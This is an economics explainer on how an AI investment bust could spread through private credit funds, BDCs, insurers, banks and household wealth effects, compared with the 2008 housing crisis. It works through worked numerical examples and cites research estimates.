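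Business development companies, or BDCs, are American private credit funds that lend mostly to small and mid-sized firms. They have to report every loan each quarter, so outsiders can see their lending, unlike the rest of private credit. Avalos, Cornelli and Eren (2026), in *AI disruption in private credit*, counted about 170 BDCs with $550 billion of assets at the end of 2025. About $115 billion of their loans, a fifth of the total, are to software companies, whose products AI may replace. A BDC can therefore lose money because AI works well, whereas the lenders to a data centre lose money if AI earns too little.

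The best figures on the private credit exposure of insurers, pension funds and banks come from *Stress in global private credit markets* (Cera, Dieckelmann and colleagues, 2026), which the ECB published in May. They cover the euro area and don't separate AI from other private credit. In the United States, private equity firms have been buying life insurers, which then tend to hold more private loans, but there seems to be no figure for how much of that money has gone into AI.

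| Holder | Latest figure | What it counts | How fast can the money leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond funds | None for AI debt | – | Usually on any day |
| Private credit funds | About $200 billion (2026) | Loans to AI companies | Mostly not before the fund closes |
| BDCs | $550 billion (end of 2025) | All assets | Listed BDCs: not at all. Others: typically up to 5% a quarter |
| Euro-area insurers | €211 billion (2025) | All private credit | Slowly |
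| Euro-area pension funds | €52 billion (2025) | All private credit | Slowly |
| Euro-area banks | €62.5 billion (2024) | Lending to private credit funds | Deposits: on any day, though many are insured |

American banks also lend to private credit funds, to the funds' investors and to the companies that borrow from the funds. Business development companies (BDCs), one type of private credit fund, owe about a dollar for every dollar of equity. On $550 billion of assets, they therefore owe roughly $275 billion to banks and bondholders together, which is a rough ceiling on what banks have lent them.

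### Furman's case for calm

On 28 November 2026 Furman published what is probably the best argument that an AI bust would not become another 2008. He notes that in 2006 many people worried about house prices, but hardly anyone worried about the triple-A securities made from mortgages, which banks were using as collateral for overnight loans. He thinks that without those securities, the housing bust would have caused a severe fall in home building but no financial crisis. He finds the AI build-out "more like the homebuilding than the securities".

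He first points to leverage. Large BDCs such as Ares Capital and Blackstone Private Credit Fund have about one dollar of debt for each dollar of equity, or leverage of 2 to 1. The firms that held the risky mortgage assets were leveraged 30 or 40 to 1, or more. If a BDC's loans lose 10 per cent of their value, the BDC loses a fifth of its equity, and the banks that lent to it lose nothing.

The lenders' own debts also last nearly as long as the loans they have made, so few of them need to borrow again every day, as Lehman did. Banks have more capital than in 2007. Households owe 66 per cent of GDP, down from 98 per cent in 2008, and spend 11 per cent of their income on debt payments, down from 16 per cent. Furman concedes that business debt and share valuations are higher than in 2007, and that the risks are growing as the hyperscalers shift from spending cash to borrowing.

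*Nervous Lenders Are Safe Lenders* argues that lenders who charge high rates know they may not get their money back, so a default would surprise them less than the failure of a triple-A security surprised banks in 2007. CoreWeave's unsecured bonds pay 9.6 per cent and now trade at a yield of about 15 per cent, and default insurance on CoreWeave and Oracle is also expensive.

### Does nervousness make lenders safe?

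The price of default insurance gives a rough probability of default. If lenders expect to recover 40 cents on the dollar, a common assumption, then:

chance of default in a year = price of insurance / (1 − 0.4)

| Borrower | Insurance (% a year) | Implied chance of default in a year (%) | Implied chance within five years (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, November 2026 | 12 | 20 | 67 |
| Oracle, November 2026 | 3 | 5 | 23 |
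| Oracle, a year earlier | 0.75 | 1.25 | 6 |

The true chances of default are probably lower, because sellers of the insurance also charge for bearing the risk. Still, investors are plainly more worried than the rating agencies. S&P rates Oracle BBB−, and only about 7 per cent of company bonds with that grade have defaulted within ten years. In early 2007, by contrast, an index of BBB subprime tranches was still trading at up to 98 cents on the dollar. Furman is right that the two booms look different in this respect.

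These are today's prices, but most of the lending happened earlier, when lenders demanded too little for the risk. Oracle sold $18 billion of bonds in September 2025, according to IESE. Two months later, insurance against its default still cost about 0.75 per cent a year, a quarter of the present price. If a ten-year bond pays 5.5 per cent and buyers then start to require 2¼ percentage points more, its price falls from 100 to about 85. CoreWeave's lenders have done worse. If its 9.6 per cent bonds have five years left, a yield of 15 per cent implies a price of about 82.

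Lenders' nervousness can also make a default more likely. A neocloud that replaces $1 billion of 9.6 per cent bonds at 15 per cent pays $54 million more in interest every year, which it may not have. Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008 because its lenders were extremely nervous and could refuse to lend the next morning. A nervous holder of a CoreWeave bond can only sell it to somebody else at a lower price, and CoreWeave keeps the money it borrowed. So the safety Furman describes seems to come mostly from long loans and low leverage, and less from lenders' nervousness than his title suggests. If AI companies began to rely on short-term borrowing, wary lenders would be a danger to them.

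The wariness is also uneven. At the end of 2025, BDCs charged software companies no more than other borrowers, and the margin over the base interest rate had been shrinking for all borrowers. Avalos and colleagues offer two explanations. The BDCs may have lent only to software firms as sound as their other borrowers, or competition to lend may have made them careless. Fewer than 1 per cent of the software loans were behind on payments, which supports the first explanation. But missed payments are a late sign of trouble, and some borrowers can postpone interest by adding it to the debt.

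Most holders of hyperscaler bonds don't seem nervous. Rating agencies often grade these companies AA− or higher, though a post on the ECB's blog in August warned that the ratings may rest on assumptions about revenue growth and borrowing that won't last. These bonds are the asset that best fits Furman's description of something everyone believes is safe. A 15 per cent fall in the price of all $520 billion would cost holders $78 billion, but the issuers earn very large profits outside AI, and there is little sign that anyone finances the bonds with overnight borrowing on the scale that banks used for mortgage securities.

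The government bond market is closer to the 2000s pattern, because hedge funds have become important buyers and use a lot of short-term borrowing. According to the Bank of England's November report, hedge funds that were cutting their debts helped to push up French government borrowing costs this year. Morningstar reports that the Bank also fears that, in a worse shock, investors who lost money on shares would sell other assets, including government bonds. A fall in AI shares would be enough to start this selling, even if AI debt were not involved.

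### The warnings from central banks

The BIS gave the starkest warning in its annual report in June, saying that a sudden repricing of risk, set off by an AI bust or higher interest rates, could hit credit markets about as hard as 2008 did (Constantin 2026, *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets*). The warning concerns the price and supply of credit to companies in general. The BIS doesn't predict bank failures like those of 2008, so its warning is consistent with Furman's view of banks. In 2008 many sound companies found borrowing expensive or impossible, and that alone did a lot of harm.

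The BIS is right to worry about borrowers who pledge the same asset more than once. Suppose a neocloud pledges the same $100 million of chips to two lenders and borrows $60 million from each. Each lender believes it has a $40 million cushion because it can't see the other loan, but the neocloud owes $120 million against $100 million of chips. If the neocloud fails and the chips sell for $70 million, a single lender would have recovered everything. Instead, the two lenders get $35 million each and lose 42 per cent of what they lent.

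Avalos and colleagues mention a dispute elsewhere in private credit, between banks over customers' unpaid bills that a borrower had pledged twice. The car-parts maker First Brands and the subprime car lender Tricolor both collapsed in the autumn of 2025, and Cera and colleagues cite them as cases of weak checks and opaque debts, possibly with some fraud. No similar case involving AI chips seems to have come to light, but such cases usually emerge after a default.

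Debt can also be hard to see when it sits at several levels. Cera and colleagues point out that private credit funds borrow little on average, but the companies they lend to have borrowed too, and so have some of their investors. Suppose a data centre worth $100 million has no guarantee behind it, and its owners put in $10 million while a fund lends the other $90 million. Half of the fund's money comes from a bank, so its investors have $45 million at stake, and they borrowed half of that. If the data centre loses 30 per cent of its value, the owners lose their $10 million and the fund loses $20 million. The investors' own money in the fund falls from $22.5 million to $2.5 million. An outsider who knew only that the fund's leverage was 2 to 1 would have had little idea how close the investors were to losing everything they put in.

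### Private credit and subprime compared

Cera and colleagues also compared private credit with subprime lending. American private credit totalled $1.4 trillion at the end of 2024, about the same as the $1.5 trillion of subprime mortgages in 2006. As a share of GDP, though, it was less than half as large, at 4.7 per cent against 10.9 per cent. Private credit also uses less leverage than subprime lending did, and most of its investors can't withdraw their money suddenly. European banks have much less invested in it than they had in American subprime.

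The comparison of size is less useful than it looks. CDOs and credit default swaps let several investors lose money on the same bad mortgages, so the total of the loans understated the total of the bets. Private credit has fewer of these extra layers, as far as anyone can tell. In its favour, the study doesn't rely on size alone. It simulates a severe shock in three stages:

1. Private credit borrowers default. One loan in ten fails and the lender loses half of it. Among software companies, three loans in ten fail and the lender loses 80 per cent.
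2. Software companies default at the same rate on their other risky debts, such as high-yield ("junk") bonds.
3. Investors panic. Share prices fall by 30 per cent and high-yield bonds by 25 per cent.

The expected loss is 5 per cent on an ordinary loan (0.1 × 0.5) and 24 per cent on a software loan (0.3 × 0.8). If a fifth of an insurer's private credit is in software, as at the BDCs, its average loss is 8.8 per cent. Euro-area insurers hold €211 billion of private credit, so the first stage would be quite mild, with losses of about €19 billion, or 0.2 per cent of their total assets.

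Nearly all the harm comes in the third stage. Insurers then lose the most money, and pension funds lose the most relative to their total assets, in both cases mainly on the shares they own. Banks lose at most 1.3 per cent of their equity across all three stages combined, because their claims on the funds are senior and fairly small.

The exercise assumes a panic, so it can't show that defaults in private credit would cause one. In an AI bust, shares might well fall before anybody defaults. The 30 per cent fall in shares in the third stage isn't far-fetched, since it lies between Furman's central estimate for the S&P 500, 25 per cent, and his pessimistic one, 35 per cent. The exercise suggests that insurers and pension funds have more to fear from AI companies' shares than from their debt, at least for now. Cera and colleagues warn that private credit could become a major source of money for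 data centres, in which case these debt exposures could grow quickly.

By November, AI was near the top of the ECB's list of concerns. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) finds that banks would lose little directly from a fall in AI assets but could be hurt through their strong links with other lenders. According to the review, valuations depend on very ambitious profit forecasts, and circular financing makes real demand hard to judge. Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026) reports that the ECB used the dot-com bubble as its historical comparison.

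A week later, the Bank of England judged that AI financing is tying markets together, making stress in one more likely to reach another. The Bank also reported that companies in the Nasdaq composite index lost over $4 trillion in value in one week of November. Hedge funds that were reducing their debts made the fall worse, but spillovers to other markets were limited and British finance held up well. The limited spillovers support Furman's view, though a sell-off that partly reversed within days is a weak test of what happens when borrowers stop paying.

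In April 2026 slides for a New York Fed symposium, the economist Samuel Hanson, speaking for himself and not the Federal Reserve, judged the risk of a truly systemic crisis remote but thought ordinary trouble in credit markets was becoming more likely. He also expected that losses on cheap private loans might turn up in unexpected places, such as insurers and pension funds.

### Loans that lenders won't renew

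An AI slump would probably reach lenders first through the developers and neoclouds that need to refinance. If a lender forecloses on a data centre and sells it cheaply, valuers will mark down similar buildings, which will make it harder for their owners to borrow.

Borrowing has become more expensive for weaker companies in 2026. The Bank of England found that lower-rated AI borrowers now pay a larger interest premium over safe debt, according to EconoTimes. Companies around the world sold far less AI-related debt in September than in June. So far, lenders seem to have raised rates more often than they have refused to lend.

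Most of the debt is also too new to need refinancing. Private credit loans to AI companies last 4.7 years on average, so a typical loan from late 2025 comes due in mid-2030. Construction loans come due earlier, as buildings are finished. Hyperion's bonds run until about 2049, so that vehicle has almost nothing to refinance. This gives AI revenue several years to catch up, but it also makes the lack of defaults in 2026 weak evidence that the loans are good.

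### Guarantees

If a tenant stops paying, lenders may turn to whoever guaranteed the debt. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion for OpenAI's site in Ohio, Meta up to $28 billion for Hyperion, and Broadcom the senior part of the $35 billion in financing for Anthropic's chips. Together these guarantees come to at most $168 billion, a little under a quarter of what the hyperscalers will spend on capital projects this year.

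Guarantees move the loss from bondholders to the guarantor's shareholders. That probably makes a chain of failures less likely, although a chipmaker that guaranteed debt would have to pay in the same slump that cut its sales. In March, BIS economists writing about AI's "shadow borrowing" listed the triggering of guarantees among the new ways a shock could spread, along with trouble refinancing the vehicles and private lenders becoming less willing to lend.

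Companies have been signing guarantees in 2026, and there is no public sign that anyone has had to pay on a large one. Meta can't owe anything on its Hyperion guarantee until it leaves the campus, which it hasn't finished building. In a crisis, it would matter most whether any guarantor had to post collateral before a default, as AIG did. Outsiders mostly can't tell, because the companies publish so few of the terms.

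### Withdrawals from private credit funds

The nearest thing to a run in 2026 has been at BDCs whose shares don't trade on a stock exchange. Investors in a listed BDC can sell their shares to other investors, and the BDC keeps its money. Investors in an unlisted one have to ask the BDC to buy their shares back, and most of these funds limit buybacks to 5 per cent of their assets a quarter.

Redemption requests rose sharply at the start of the year. Cera and colleagues attribute them to worries about loan quality and about software companies in particular. Early in 2026, one large fund exceeded its payout limit for the first time. In the third quarter, investors in 19 funds asked for $13.8 billion, or 11.5 per cent of the funds' net value, according to HedgeCo's *KKR’s K-FITS Met All Redemption Requests* (2026). The funds paid about 40 per cent of that and left $8.2 billion unpaid.

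Redemption requests varied widely between funds. Investors in KKR's K-FITS fund asked to redeem 5.06 per cent of the shares, and the fund paid them all. At Blue Owl Technology Income Corp., they asked to redeem 39 per cent. Under a 5 per cent limit, each investor would get about 13 per cent of the amount requested, so someone who asked for $100,000 would receive about $12,800 and have to ask again next quarter. Investors who know this have a reason to ask for more than they want, so some of the 39 per cent is probably exaggerated, though there is no way to tell how much.

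Redemption pressure has eased a little since the second quarter, when requests across these funds were 12.7 per cent. KSL's *Private credit roundup* reports that requests fell again at Blue Owl's flagship fund, and its *BlackRock private credit fund redemption requests ease in third quarter* describes a similar fall at BlackRock's. Requests stayed high at a Morgan Stanley fund, where earlier ones were still outstanding, according to KSL's *Morgan Stanley private credit fund redemption requests remain elevated in third quarter*.

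The limit stops a fund from having to sell everything in a week, which prevents the kind of collapse Bear Stearns suffered. But Avalos and colleagues note that a fund's cash and loan repayments usually can't cover withdrawals of 5 per cent every quarter, so the fund has to borrow or sell loans. Suppose a fund has $20 billion of loans, $10 billion of debt and $10 billion of equity, and borrows to pay every withdrawal. After a year its equity is down to $8.1 billion and its debt is up to $11.9 billion. American law lets most BDCs borrow up to two dollars per dollar of equity, a ceiling this fund would reach after about two years. The IMF found in April that the ability of such funds to cope depends heavily on how severe the shock is.

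Forced sales of software loans could also spread losses from one BDC to others. About 60 per cent of BDCs' software lending now goes to companies that borrow from seven or more BDCs, up from under 10 per cent in 2015. If one BDC sold its share of a loan at a low price, the others would have to reconsider what their own shares were worth. The five largest BDCs hold about 37 per cent of these loans, so a few managers would take much of the loss.

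Investors have been leaving private credit funds because AI models improved, and a collapse in AI spending might help software companies that had been losing customers to those models. In principle, the funds' software loans and data-centre loans therefore hedge each other, but the hedge is unreliable because frightened savers are unlikely to distinguish between the two when they withdraw their money. In 2008, investors sold credit-card securities along with subprime ones.

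### Insurers

A life insurer can comfortably hold a 24-year data-centre bond because it owes money to policyholders over decades. Cera and colleagues therefore think insurers and pension funds could withstand even the third stage of their simulation. AIG needed rescuing because its swaps and securities lending obliged it to produce cash at short notice, an obligation that an insurer doesn't take on by simply owning bonds.

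However, insurers have more leverage than Furman's comparison covers. A life insurer with $100 of assets and $92 of promises to policyholders has $8 of equity. If $10 of the assets is AI debt that loses 30 per cent of its value, the insurer loses $3, or more than a third of its equity. A BDC with the same proportion of bad loans would lose 6 per cent of its equity. Policyholders may not be able to withdraw their money quickly, but a regulator could make the insurer stop selling policies or raise new money, and the insurer might sell other bonds to look safer.

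So far this hasn't happened. The ECB found in November that euro-area insurers and pension funds had weathered this year's rising interest rates and market swings. American life insurers owned by private equity firms are harder to judge, since the same group may run both the insurer and the funds it invests in. Hanson's slides suggest that the chain from an unpaid lease to a weak insurer could be long and hard to follow.

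### Bank credit lines

Banks are the backup lenders in this chain, as they were in 2007 for the vehicles that sold commercial paper. The BIS says that banks provide similar credit lines to AI financing vehicles. Private credit funds also have such lines. If investors withdraw and new funding stops, the funds and vehicles will all draw on their lines within the same few weeks, and banks will have to find cash for borrowers that other lenders are avoiding.

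A bank that lends to a private credit fund would probably get most of its money back. If it has lent the fund $50 against $100 of loans, those loans have to lose half their value before the bank loses anything, and even the software loans in the ECB's simulation lose only 24 per cent. Banks also hold far more capital and ready cash than in 2007. Private credit has caused some losses, including fraud-related charges at one global bank linked to a large private credit firm, according to Avalos and colleagues, but none large enough to threaten a big bank.

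These reassuring figures leave out part of the risk. The €62.5 billion that euro-area banks have lent to private credit is based on 2024 data from 12 banks and counts only money that the funds had already drawn. If a bank had promised a fund €3 billion and paid out €1 billion, the total would include only the €1 billion, but in a panic the fund would ask for the other €2 billion.

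## How losses reach people who never invested

When nervous fund managers demand cash from banks, the banks have less to lend to shops and factories, whose workers may then lose their jobs. A crash also reaches people in other ways. For example, a waiter in Las Vegas in 2008 who rented his flat and owned no shares could have lost his job even if no bank had failed. Some of his regular customers were out-of-work builders, and others had started eating at home after their houses lost much of their value. The city, short of tax revenue, was also cutting services he used.

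### Debt puts the loss on the borrower

Suppose a family buys a $300,000 house with a 20 per cent down payment of $60,000 and a $240,000 loan. If the price falls by 20 per cent, the family loses its $60,000 and the lender loses nothing. A retired neighbour who owns an identical house outright also loses $60,000, but still has a house worth $240,000.

After a 30 per cent fall in price, which was the national average, the family owes $30,000 more than the house is worth. It can't refinance, and it can't sell and move to a city with more jobs unless it finds the $30,000. Mortgage borrowers tend to be younger and poorer than the people whose savings fund the loans, so the largest losses from falling house prices go to the people least able to bear them.

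Few people buy shares with borrowed money. A saver who owns $60,000 of shares outright still has $48,000 after a 20 per cent fall. Some investors borrow from their brokers, but they owed only a little over $1 trillion in late 2025, a small sum compared with the value of the American stock market.

Foreclosures also lowered the value of homes whose owners had never missed a payment. Campbell, Giglio and Pathak, in *Forced Sales and House Prices* (2011), studied two decades of sales in Massachusetts. Foreclosed houses sold for about 27 per cent less than similar ones, and each foreclosure within a twentieth of a mile (about 80 metres) lowered the price of a house by about 1 per cent. Five foreclosures that close to a $200,000 house would therefore have lowered its price by about $10,000. An empty data centre probably lowers the value of nearby homes much less.

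### What homeowners stopped buying

In theory, a fall in house prices needn't reduce spending. People who plan to stay in their homes need somewhere to live whatever it costs, and after the fall they still have the same home and the same income. Mian, Rao and Sufi (2013) tested this in *Household Balance Sheets, Consumption, and the Economic Slump*, using the American crash, which hit some places far harder than others. Between 2006 and 2009, the worst-hit tenth of ZIP codes lost 45 per cent of their net worth because of house prices, while the least affected tenth gained slightly.

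They measured car purchases by counting new-car registrations in each buyer's ZIP code, wherever the dealer was. They measured other shopping by county, using a 5 per cent sample of MasterCard transactions scaled up to match the official retail figures.

When a town's main factory closes, both spending and house prices fall, so a researcher comparing towns could mistake one for the cause of the other. To get around this, Mian and colleagues used differences in how much land was available for building. Where land was scarce, prices rose more in the boom and fell more in the bust, for reasons that had little to do with local employers.

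When falling house prices cut a county's net worth by 10 per cent, its residents' spending fell by 6 to 8 per cent. For each dollar lost on their homes, people spent 5 to 7 cents less, cutting back most on durable goods such as cars and least on groceries. The cut per dollar lost was three times as large in ZIP codes with average incomes under $35,000 as in those with averages over $200,000, and three times as large where homeowners had owed 90 per cent of their homes' value as where they had owed 30 per cent.

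Who bears a loss affects how much spending falls. Suppose indebted owners spend 12 cents less for each dollar they lose, and owners with small mortgages spend 4 cents less. A loss of $100 billion would cut spending by $12 billion if it fell on the indebted owners and by $4 billion if it fell on the others. Indebted owners cut back more partly because their access to credit shrinks more. For the same fall in home values, poorer and more indebted places had larger drops in credit scores and in the amount people could borrow against their homes.

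American households and non-profit organisations lost about $14 trillion of net worth, and Bivens attributes half the loss of wealth in the crisis to housing. If yearly spending falls by 5 to 7 cents for each dollar of housing wealth lost, a housing loss of $7 trillion would have cut spending by roughly $350 billion to $490 billion a year, or about 2.4 to 3.4 per cent of GDP at the time. The 5 to 7 cents include some knock-on effects, such as lower spending by people who lose their jobs when local shops close.

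Kaplan, Mitman and Violante, whose simulations traced the boom to beliefs, also challenged this work. According to Equitable Growth's *How important was leverage after the U.S. housing bubble burst?*, they found that once they accounted for the fall in house prices, borrowers' debt explained little more of the drop in spending. But their data covered purchases like groceries and cleaning supplies, and debt probably matters more for cars, which people often buy on credit. The disagreement matters for AI because American households owe much less now than in 2008. Lower debt should soften the effect of an AI crash if Mian and colleagues are right, but it would help less if the size of the loss is what matters.

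### From empty shops to lost jobs

In *What explains high unemployment?*, Mian and Sufi connected lost spending to lost jobs by comparing two kinds of employers. Restaurants and shops depend on local customers. A furniture factory sells all over the country, so it suffers about equally whether the customers who stopped buying live in Nevada or Texas. If weak household spending caused the job losses, restaurant jobs should have disappeared mainly where housing wealth collapsed, while factory jobs disappeared everywhere, and this is what happened between 2007 and 2009.

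They then estimated the total. Suppose residents of a county spend 10 per cent less and its restaurants cut 10 per cent of their staff. If residents cut their spending on sofas in the same proportion, the restaurant losses also indicate how many factory jobs were lost in other states. On this reasoning, the damage to households' finances accounted for almost 4 million lost jobs, or 65 per cent of the losses in their data.

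The published version, *What Explains the 2007–2009 Drop in Employment?* (Mian and Sufi, 2014), rules out several other causes of the job losses, including local dependence on construction and tighter lending in particular counties. It also finds that factories in the worst-hit counties did not expand to hire the people restaurants and shops had let go.

The 65 per cent estimate is less certain than the pattern behind it. It assumes people cut both kinds of spending equally, but Mian, Rao and Sufi found that they cut spending on durable goods more. Comparing counties also can't isolate the effect of a panic that hit every county at once. If news of Lehman's failure made indebted homeowners cut back especially hard, the method would attribute the resulting job losses to housing.

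Employers' debts made job losses worse. Giroud and Mueller (2017), in *Firm Leverage, Consumer Demand, and Unemployment during the Great Recession*, found that when local customers spent less, heavily indebted firms cut more jobs than firms with little debt. A chain with large interest payments may have to close branches in a bad year when a chain with little debt could keep its staff. Furman's figures show that business debt is higher now than in 2007, so a fall in spending may now lead to more job cuts than it did then, even though households' finances have improved.

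### Panic or housing

Mondragon (2015), in *How does household credit affect employment?*, describes the main rival explanations of the recession. Mian and Sufi emphasise households' loss of wealth, Chodorow-Reich and others emphasise banks withdrawing credit from firms, and a third group emphasises lenders cutting off credit to households.

Baker thinks housing explains nearly all of the downturn. Home construction fell from 6.7 per cent of GDP at the end of 2005 to 2.4 per cent in the third quarter of 2010, and he estimates that homeowners' lost wealth cut yearly demand by another 1 to 2 per cent of GDP. Together, these reduced demand by 5.3 to 6.3 per cent of GDP, which only a very large government stimulus could have replaced quickly. In his view, fraudulent loans and securitization contributed only by making the bubble bigger.

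Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the crisis, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Real Effects of Disrupted Credit* (2018). He used daily financial prices to build separate measures of stress in housing, banks' solvency, short-term funding and non-mortgage lending. The measures of panic in funding and credit markets predicted the later falls in output and employment well, and the housing measure added little. He accepts that households' weak finances contributed to the start of the recession and to the slow recovery, but blames the panic for the recession's unusual depth. His finding may be right, but it also helps to justify the rescue he ran.

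Chodorow-Reich (2014) found evidence that trouble at banks led to job losses at the firms that borrowed from them. Firms tend to stay with the same bank, so he compared firms whose usual lenders were in trouble when Lehman failed with similar firms whose lenders were healthy. The firms with troubled lenders found it harder to get loans and cut more jobs. He attributes between a third and a half of the job losses at small and medium-sized firms in his sample in the year after Lehman's failure to the withdrawal of credit.

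The timing also supports Bernanke's account. About half of the fall in home construction had happened by the end of 2007, when unemployment was still only 5 per cent, and the worst job losses came just after Lehman's collapse. Baker's defenders could answer that rising exports and a boom in commercial building hid the damage until 2008. They could also point out that employment took years to recover after the panic ended in mid-2009, which is easier to explain if households were still paying down debt.

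Both explanations seem to be needed. Equitable Growth's *Reviewing Ryan Avent's Review* (2014) argues that Mian, Sufi and Baker explain part of what happened, and that banking, monetary policy and government budgets explain the rest. The estimates of jobs lost through each route can't simply be added up, because banks in trouble over mortgages also cancelled homeowners' credit lines.

The long loans and patient lenders behind the AI build-out are very reassuring if Bernanke is right, but much less so if Baker is right that a large enough fall in wealth and investment can cause a recession without a run. The dot-com bust led to such a recession in 2001. It was mild in terms of GDP, but Baker points out that employment took four years to regain its earlier level, then the longest such wait since the Depression.

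### Who owns the shares

A fall in the value of AI companies would hit shareholders first. Shares and mutual funds make up 31 per cent of American households' net worth, up from 26 per cent in 2000, according to Econbrowser's *Equities Held by Households, 2000 and Now* (2026). The Economist, in an article republished by The Nightly as *How AI setback, high valuations, falling stocks, weak consumer demand could spark*, put the share at 21 per cent, apparently using a narrower definition, but also found it higher than at the dot-com peak.

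More Americans own shares than four decades ago, according to Morelli's *Has Broader Stock Market Participation Changed How Interest Rates Affect the Economy?* (2026), but most of the value still belongs to a few of them. RBC Economics estimates that wealthy households own about 87% of the value of company shares, according to Briefs, a financial newsletter. The direct losses from an AI crash would therefore fall mainly on people who could absorb them, whereas housing wealth was spread far more widely.

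Mark Zandi, the chief economist at Moody's, argues that the richest fifth of Americans are driving the economy's growth and that their spending depends on share prices (Pringle, 2026, *The richest 20% are the only ones powering the U.S. economy*). If he is right, a fall in share prices could hurt a restaurant worker who owns no shares, because richer customers would spend less. The Overshoot, an economics newsletter, calls such fears misplaced. It found that rich consumers were contributing about as much to spending growth as they usually do, and that Americans at every income level were in their best financial shape in decades.

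### Cents on the dollar

The wealth effect is the change in households' spending when the value of what they own changes. Economists usually express it in cents of yearly spending per dollar of wealth. At 3 cents, a household whose shares lose $100,000 spends $3,000 less a year.

One way to measure how share prices affect spending is to compare places, as with housing. When share prices rise, counties whose residents own a lot of shares gain jobs in local shops and services, but not in industries that sell to the rest of the country. The size of the gains implies that people spend about 3.2 cents more a year for each extra dollar of share wealth. The same evidence suggests that a 20 per cent rise in share prices increases the hours Americans work by at least 0.7 per cent within two years, unless the Federal Reserve raises interest rates to offset it. A fall of that size would presumably reduce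 hours by roughly as much.

Other estimates range widely. Econbrowser cites Federal Reserve research that estimates the effect at 3.4 cents in 2000 and 2.6 cents in 2019. The decline makes sense if wealth has become more concentrated, because a billionaire who loses a million dollars probably won't spend much less. However, Ma (2025) reports an Oxford Economics estimate that the effect has risen from under 2 cents in 2010 to 5 cents.

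Furman thinks American households have spent only about 1 cent of each dollar of stock gains since the pandemic. According to *Mysteries of the AI Bubble* (Baker, 2026), his reason is that consumption is not especially high as a share of GDP, despite an enormous rise in share prices. Furman concludes that because households spent little of their gains, they won't need to cut back dramatically if share prices fall.

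Baker replies that some of the missing wealth effect may have gone into expensive houses. Official statistics count buying a home as investment, and they measure what owners spend on housing by what it would cost to rent the same home. Since the pandemic, the cost of buying has risen about 20 per cent more than rents. If homeowners regard the extra money as spending, their consumption is about $530 billion a year higher than the statistics show, or 1.6 per cent of GDP. The argument is speculative, as Baker acknowledges, but his conclusion that a fall in share prices could also bring down house prices is plausible.

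Delay is another possible explanation. Jared Bernstein, in his newsletter econjared, puts the effect at 3 to 4 cents per dollar but says it takes time to appear. The S&P 500 had gained over $15 trillion in the year to August 2026. On his figures, that would eventually raise yearly spending by more than $500 billion, with the increase spread over several years. If households hadn't yet spent much of those gains, losing them quickly would cost the economy less than a simple multiplication suggests. It would also mean that Furman's 1 cent figure is low partly because the gains are recent.

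| Estimate | Wealth effect (cents per dollar) | Yearly spending lost after a $10 trillion fall in share wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Furman, since the pandemic | 1 | $100 billion |
| Bivens | 2 | $200 billion |
| Federal Reserve research for 2019 | 2.6 | $260 billion |
| Comparison of counties | 3.2 | $320 billion |
| Bernstein | 3 to 4 | $300 billion to $400 billion |
| Oxford Economics | 5 | $500 billion |

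### A loss of $10 trillion

If this autumn's loss of nearly $10 trillion fell entirely on American households and lasted, a wealth effect of 3 cents on the dollar would cut their spending by $300 billion a year, or about 1 per cent of GDP. The average American worker produces roughly $200,000 of output a year, so $300 billion is the output of about 1.5 million workers. Job losses could be lower, because some of the spending would have gone on imports and firms may accept smaller profits before they fire people, or higher if those who lose their jobs also stop spending. The housing crash and the recession eliminated 8.8 million jobs.

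The calculation somewhat overstates the drop in American spending, because foreigners own perhaps a fifth of American shares. American households would bear about $8 trillion of a $10 trillion loss, and if they cut spending by 3 cents per dollar lost, they would spend $240 billion less.

Forecasts of how much a crash would cut spending differ mostly because they assume different falls in share prices. Bivens assumes a loss of $10 trillion and a 2-cent cut in spending for each dollar lost, which would reduce spending by 0.65 per cent of GDP. He calls this a heavy drag that probably wouldn't push a healthy economy into recession. Baker assumes a 30 per cent fall, or $24 trillion, and a 3-cent cut per dollar, which would reduce spending by $720 billion, a bit more than 2 per cent of GDP. He thinks a recession is almost certain if AI investment collapses as well. Leaving out foreign owners' losses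 would lower his figure to about $580 billion. The Economist estimates that a fall like the dot-com bust would reduce spending by 1.6 per cent of GDP.

*Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption* (Mitra and Rapach, 2026), a paper by two Atlanta Fed economists, models falls of 25, 35 and 50 per cent in the S&P 500. It projects drops in consumption that are large by historical standards, and finds that spending now responds more strongly to the stock market than it used to. That can happen even if households cut spending by less for each dollar they lose, provided they own enough additional shares. Suppose households own shares worth one year's spending and cut spending by 3.4 cents for each dollar lost. A 10 per cent fall in shares then cuts spending by 0.34 per cent. If they later own shares worth two years' spending and cut spending by 2.6 cents for each dollar lost, the same fall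 cuts spending by 0.52 per cent.

### When the building stops

Data centres also support the economy while companies are building them. Fortune (2025) reported Furman's calculation that spending on computers, related equipment and software was 4 per cent of American GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 per cent of GDP growth. Many people took this to mean that the country would have been close to recession without AI. Furman doubted it because, without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other industries would have grown more.

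Imports make the 92 per cent misleading too. If an American company buys a $100 server from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $100, and the two cancel out because GDP counts only domestic production. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that data centres and chip factories added an average of 0.4 percentage points a year to American growth over the three years to mid-2025, and warn that imports may mean even that is too high.

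Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated the net effect with FRB/US, the model the Federal Reserve's staff use for forecasting. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3 per cent of GDP above its earlier trend. Furman assumed that three quarters of this was imported, which left about 0.3 per cent of GDP for American producers. In the model, the build-out raised GDP by 0.3 per cent. Adding the rise in share prices increased that to 0.6 per cent and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

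In a simulation where shares lost their AI gains, growth fell by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the next. That would be unpleasant but far from a recession. UH News' *U.S. would be growing more slowly without AI boom* (2026) reports a similar conclusion from economists at the University of Hawaii. In the Economic Policy Institute's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy*, Bivens also judges the stock boom's effect on consumption more important than the investment.

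A bust could help some industries. Over the past year, factory construction fell by 22 per cent and office construction by 13 per cent, after adjusting for costs. High interest rates, which the AI boom helps sustain, are probably part of the cause. If data-centre building stopped and the Federal Reserve cut rates, some of the electricians and concrete crews could move to other projects.

Furman acknowledges in *What If?* that the model handles the financial system poorly, ignores many differences between consumers and tends to produce small responses. Its estimate of half a point therefore applies to a bust in which credit keeps flowing, and is probably conservative.

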